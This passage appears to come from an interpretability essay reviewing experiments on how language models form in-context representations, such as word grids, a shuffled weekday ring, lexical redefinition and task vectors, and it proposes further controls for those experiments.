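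The statistical account predicts that transfer will fail, since a model that only recalls pairs has no information about what lies two rows down. We would also expect transfer to fail if the model encodes the layout but can't use it. This could happen if the layout forms only in the later layers, which would leave few layers to find a word, move two places and name the result. Lepori and colleagues suggest making the representations available to earlier layers. If copying late-layer vectors back into an earlier layer improved accuracy on the rules, it would mean that the model had computed the information, but too late to use it.

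The follow-up's prompts could also help to show whether a model uses a map of the grid or chains together recalled pairs. The only two-step route from "milk" to "opera" passes through "plane". If the walk never crossed between "milk" and "plane", a model that looked up neighbours of neighbours would not reach "opera", but a model with the whole layout still could. Some edges go uncrossed by chance, because the walks are only 48 to 80 words long and the 4×4 grid has 24 edges. Researchers could compare accuracy on questions where the route includes an uncrossed edge with accuracy on questions where the walk crossed both edges, after allowing for elimination and colour.

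## What happens when the words already have related meanings, or the context is ordinary text?

The words on the 4×4 grid had no obvious connection before the walk began, so few existing associations could interfere with the new arrangement. By contrast, Engels and colleagues (2024) had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle that follows the calendar. Park and colleagues tested whether a prompt could override that order.

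### The shuffled week

They put the days of the week on a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours, as in the experiment with fruit and vegetables. They write that they shuffled the days at random, but according to a caption, none of the new links joins days that are adjacent in the week. Only 23 of the 360 possible rings meet that condition, so if the caption is right, they may have picked the order deliberately.

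After layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle. Lines drawn between the new neighbours crossed that circle and formed a star. On the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a ring. Park and colleagues split the Dirichlet energy by component and found that the fall came from the third and fourth.

The model's predictions did change. At first it mostly predicted the days just before and after the current one in the calendar. The probability of those days fell very quickly, then slowly, while the probability of the new neighbours rose. The two stages need not reflect two kinds of learning. A model that no longer follows the calendar, but spreads its probability evenly over the seven days, still gives the calendar neighbours 2/7 of it (29 per cent). That 29 per cent can disappear only as the model learns the new pairs.

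So the prompt added a second arrangement and left the first in place. This is the ambiguous outcome of the override test, because the experiment measured only next-word predictions. To find out whether the days had taken on a new meaning, an experimenter would have to use them for something else in the same prompt, such as asking for the day after Monday. Even then, an answer of "Tuesday" wouldn't show that the model had learned nothing, since a person who learns the ring as a game would also still know the calendar.

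The experiment could also supply the control that the grid interventions lacked. Each day has its own position on both circles, so either pair of components identifies the day, but only the third and fourth components arrange the days as the prompt does. An experimenter could give "Monday" the coordinates of "Thursday" on one pair of components, then on the other, with edits of equal size. If both edits led the model to predict Thursday's new neighbours equally often, the effect would come from the word's identity. If only the edit to the third and fourth components did, that would be much stronger evidence that the new arrangement plays a causal role.

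### Would neighbour mixing give the same picture?

Arditi's toy model in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* starts from random vectors, so it doesn't cover calendar words that training has already arranged in a circle, but the same calculation can be extended to them. Mixing still multiplies the variance of each pattern by $(1+a\lambda)^2$, where $a$ is the mixing strength, but the calendar circle starts with more variance than the other patterns.

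Two of the 23 possible rings are symmetrical. One links days two apart (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday and so on), and the other links days three apart (Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday and so on). Each circle takes up two components. If the calendar patterns start with ten times the variance of the others, the calendar pair has 83 per cent of the total at the start and the other two pairs have 8 per cent each. A plain list of words would give $a=0.5$, as on the ring of fruit and vegetables.

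| New links join days | Mixing strength $a$ | Calendar circle | New ring | Remaining pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two apart | 0.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Two apart | 1 | 70% | 30% | under 1% |
| Three apart | 0.5 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Three apart | 1 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the first three rows, the calendar circle appears in the first two components and the new ring in the next two, as in Llama. Neighbour mixing on top of pretrained vectors can therefore explain this pattern, even if the model doesn't keep two sets of meanings apart.

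The last row shows how to test this. Days three apart are nearly opposite each other on the calendar circle, so averaging them almost cancels the circle. If mixing produces the new ring, the calendar circle should lose more variance when the links join days three apart than when they join days two apart. The semantic account gives no reason to expect that difference. Park and colleagues report only one ring, so the comparison would need one more.

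The new ring may also have partly existed from the start. If the pretrained vectors don't form a perfect circle, their next strongest pattern may go around twice in a week. Plotted on its own, that pattern puts days that are three apart next to each other. A model could then show one of the two symmetrical rings in its third and fourth components before reading any pairs. The fall in energy as the context grows is therefore better evidence that the prompt created the ring than the plot is.

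### Redefining a word in a sentence

A prompt can also explicitly redefine a word. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) measured how much the old meaning interferes. A typical prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The measure is the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital", a word that fits the old meaning. In the control prompts, a neutral word such as "class" replaces "doctor", while the two answers stay the same.

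Interference was positive on average in all 11 model settings, across Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral models. Using the familiar word cut the odds of the new answer by a geometric average factor of between 3.7 and 15, depending on the setting. In one version of the "doctor" prompt, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's odds still favored "forest" by about 3,000 to 1, compared with about 17 million to 1 with bland words. So the old association can persist even when the model gives the right answer, as the calendar circle did in the shuffled week. Interference was greater for words with stronger old associations, except where the new meaning was the word's opposite.

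This task still doesn't require the model to understand the new meaning. "Forest" appears in the prompt and "hospital" doesn't, so the model could find "doctor" in the definition and copy the word paired with it. A stricter test would accept only words that the prompt doesn't contain, such as "tree".

Wang then looked for the activations responsible in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only opposites, such as a prompt that defines "small" as "big". Wang copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the defined word in the question. Patching all three restored 92 to 106 per cent of the lost preference for the new answer. Patching only the two positions of the defined word restored 59 to 89 per cent at the same layers.

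The new meaning is the same token in both prompts, so the extra recovery must come from contextual information in its vector. This information could be a link between the word and its new meaning, or a trace of the defined word that a copying mechanism uses. Copying would also need such a trace at this position, and would work better if the trace matched the word in the question. When Wang replaced the activation at this position with one from another item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. However, the other items usually had a different new meaning, so the swap usually changed the identity of the word at this position as well as its link to the definition. Wang acknowledges this and suggests using activations from items with the same new meaning. The interventions on the grid have the same weakness.

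In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) used a task that is harder to explain by copying. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then gave it a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs from 30 words, the probability of the redefined word ("letter") rose from 0 to 59 per cent, and the probability of the usual word ("mouse") fell from 18 to 2 per cent.

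An induction circuit can't explain this result, because "gray" hasn't appeared earlier. Repetition alone can't explain it either, since the instruction contains both words and only one of them gained. The model had to infer that a mouse belonged in the sentence and then apply the definition, a use of the word that a list of its neighbours wouldn't supply.

Adding an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs after the same instruction undid the effect, and the model preferred "mouse" again. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect. The model was therefore combining the definition with later evidence about how people use the word. This is closer to what conceptual role semantics requires than predicting the next step of a walk is.

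Goworek and Dubossarsky caution that a model could produce these completions by writing "letter" wherever it would otherwise write "mouse", without interpreting "letter" any differently. One of their alternative instructions, tested on 56 pairs, told the model to change only how it interpreted the words and not how it produced them. They report the same overall pattern with every wording they tried. If the model was still writing "letter" for "mouse" under that instruction, it had probably learned a substitution rule. They tested one model and didn't examine its activations, so their results give no information about the geometry.

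Learning a word from use alone can be harder. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) gives examples in which the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B sees an invented word in one sentence and has to define it. In "this food [new word] the patient", the new word stands for "revitalizes", but the model defined it as "a type of food". This definition fits the neighboring word "food" but not the new word's role as a verb. A version fine-tuned for word learning gave "to make something more intense or strong", so the failure seems to come from the original model's training rather than its architecture.

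### Representations that work in a new prompt

The evidence is stronger for tasks than for words. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite. Each example was a question and an answer, marked "Q:" and "A:". They tested whether a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated from the vectors at these markers, and whether the model would perform the task on a new word if they copied one of these vectors into a prompt with no examples.

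Once the prompt had shown at least one full example, the classifier succeeded almost perfectly at all the markers. The transfer, however, mostly worked only with the vector at the colon just before the answer. Copied vectors at the other markers usually had almost no effect, and Li and colleagues call these representations inert. They found the same contrast in Qwen3 models.

The result supports the distinction between decodable and usable information outside random walks. But some of the decodable information may just be traces of nearby words, which word vectors on the grid also contain. Because the tasks use different vocabularies, such traces in a marker's vector could be enough to reveal the task. Accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary, which makes this explanation less likely, but the vectors could still contain traces of the pattern in the examples.

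The vector before the answer clearly does more. The new prompt contains no word pairs for an induction circuit to copy, yet the model gives the opposite of a word it hasn't seen in the examples. The vectors also worked better when they came from prompts with more examples. These vectors causally affect the model's output in another context, which researchers have not yet shown for the map of the grid.

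But the model had already learned about opposites and capital cities in training. The vector may only select which learned task to perform, whereas the place of "apple" on a random grid is new. The method also had limits within familiar tasks. For two counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves produced. When a prompt combined several different tasks, the vector usually restored only the first.

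Bakalova and colleagues give evidence that mixing between positions can help a model perform a task, so not all of it is a by-product. In Gemma-2 2B, the paths they traced explain at least 90 per cent of performance on few-shot prompts. On some of these tasks, the model needs information that each example's representation picks up from earlier examples, mostly the one just before it. This information includes which inputs and outputs are possible.

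### How far random walks can be generalised

We can't tell from results on random walks how models represent words defined in ordinary text. On a walk, copying the previous word always adds a neighbour, but in an ordinary sentence that word is often "the" or "is", so copying it reveals little about meaning.

We therefore can't assume that Arditi's explanation of the map also applies to definitions. The success of redefinition doesn't support Park and colleagues' reading of the map either, because the model may handle definitions by a different mechanism. Geometric measures can also behave differently across tasks, and *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* found that straightening did so in few-shot tasks.

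If vectors matched structure in ordinary text, researchers would also need to test whether the model uses that structure. The studies of redefined words test use, but none maps how the redefined words are arranged relative to one another.

An experiment could combine the two by describing the grid in sentences. "The apple is next to the bird" states an edge, but the word before "bird" is "the", so a previous-token head can't pass "apple" directly to it. The experimenter would plot the model's representations of the 16 words from many such sentences and ask the model questions about the layout. If the grid appeared, other heads must have gathered information about each word's neighbours. If the model answered correctly but no grid appeared, it could use the layout without arranging its representations of the words in a grid.
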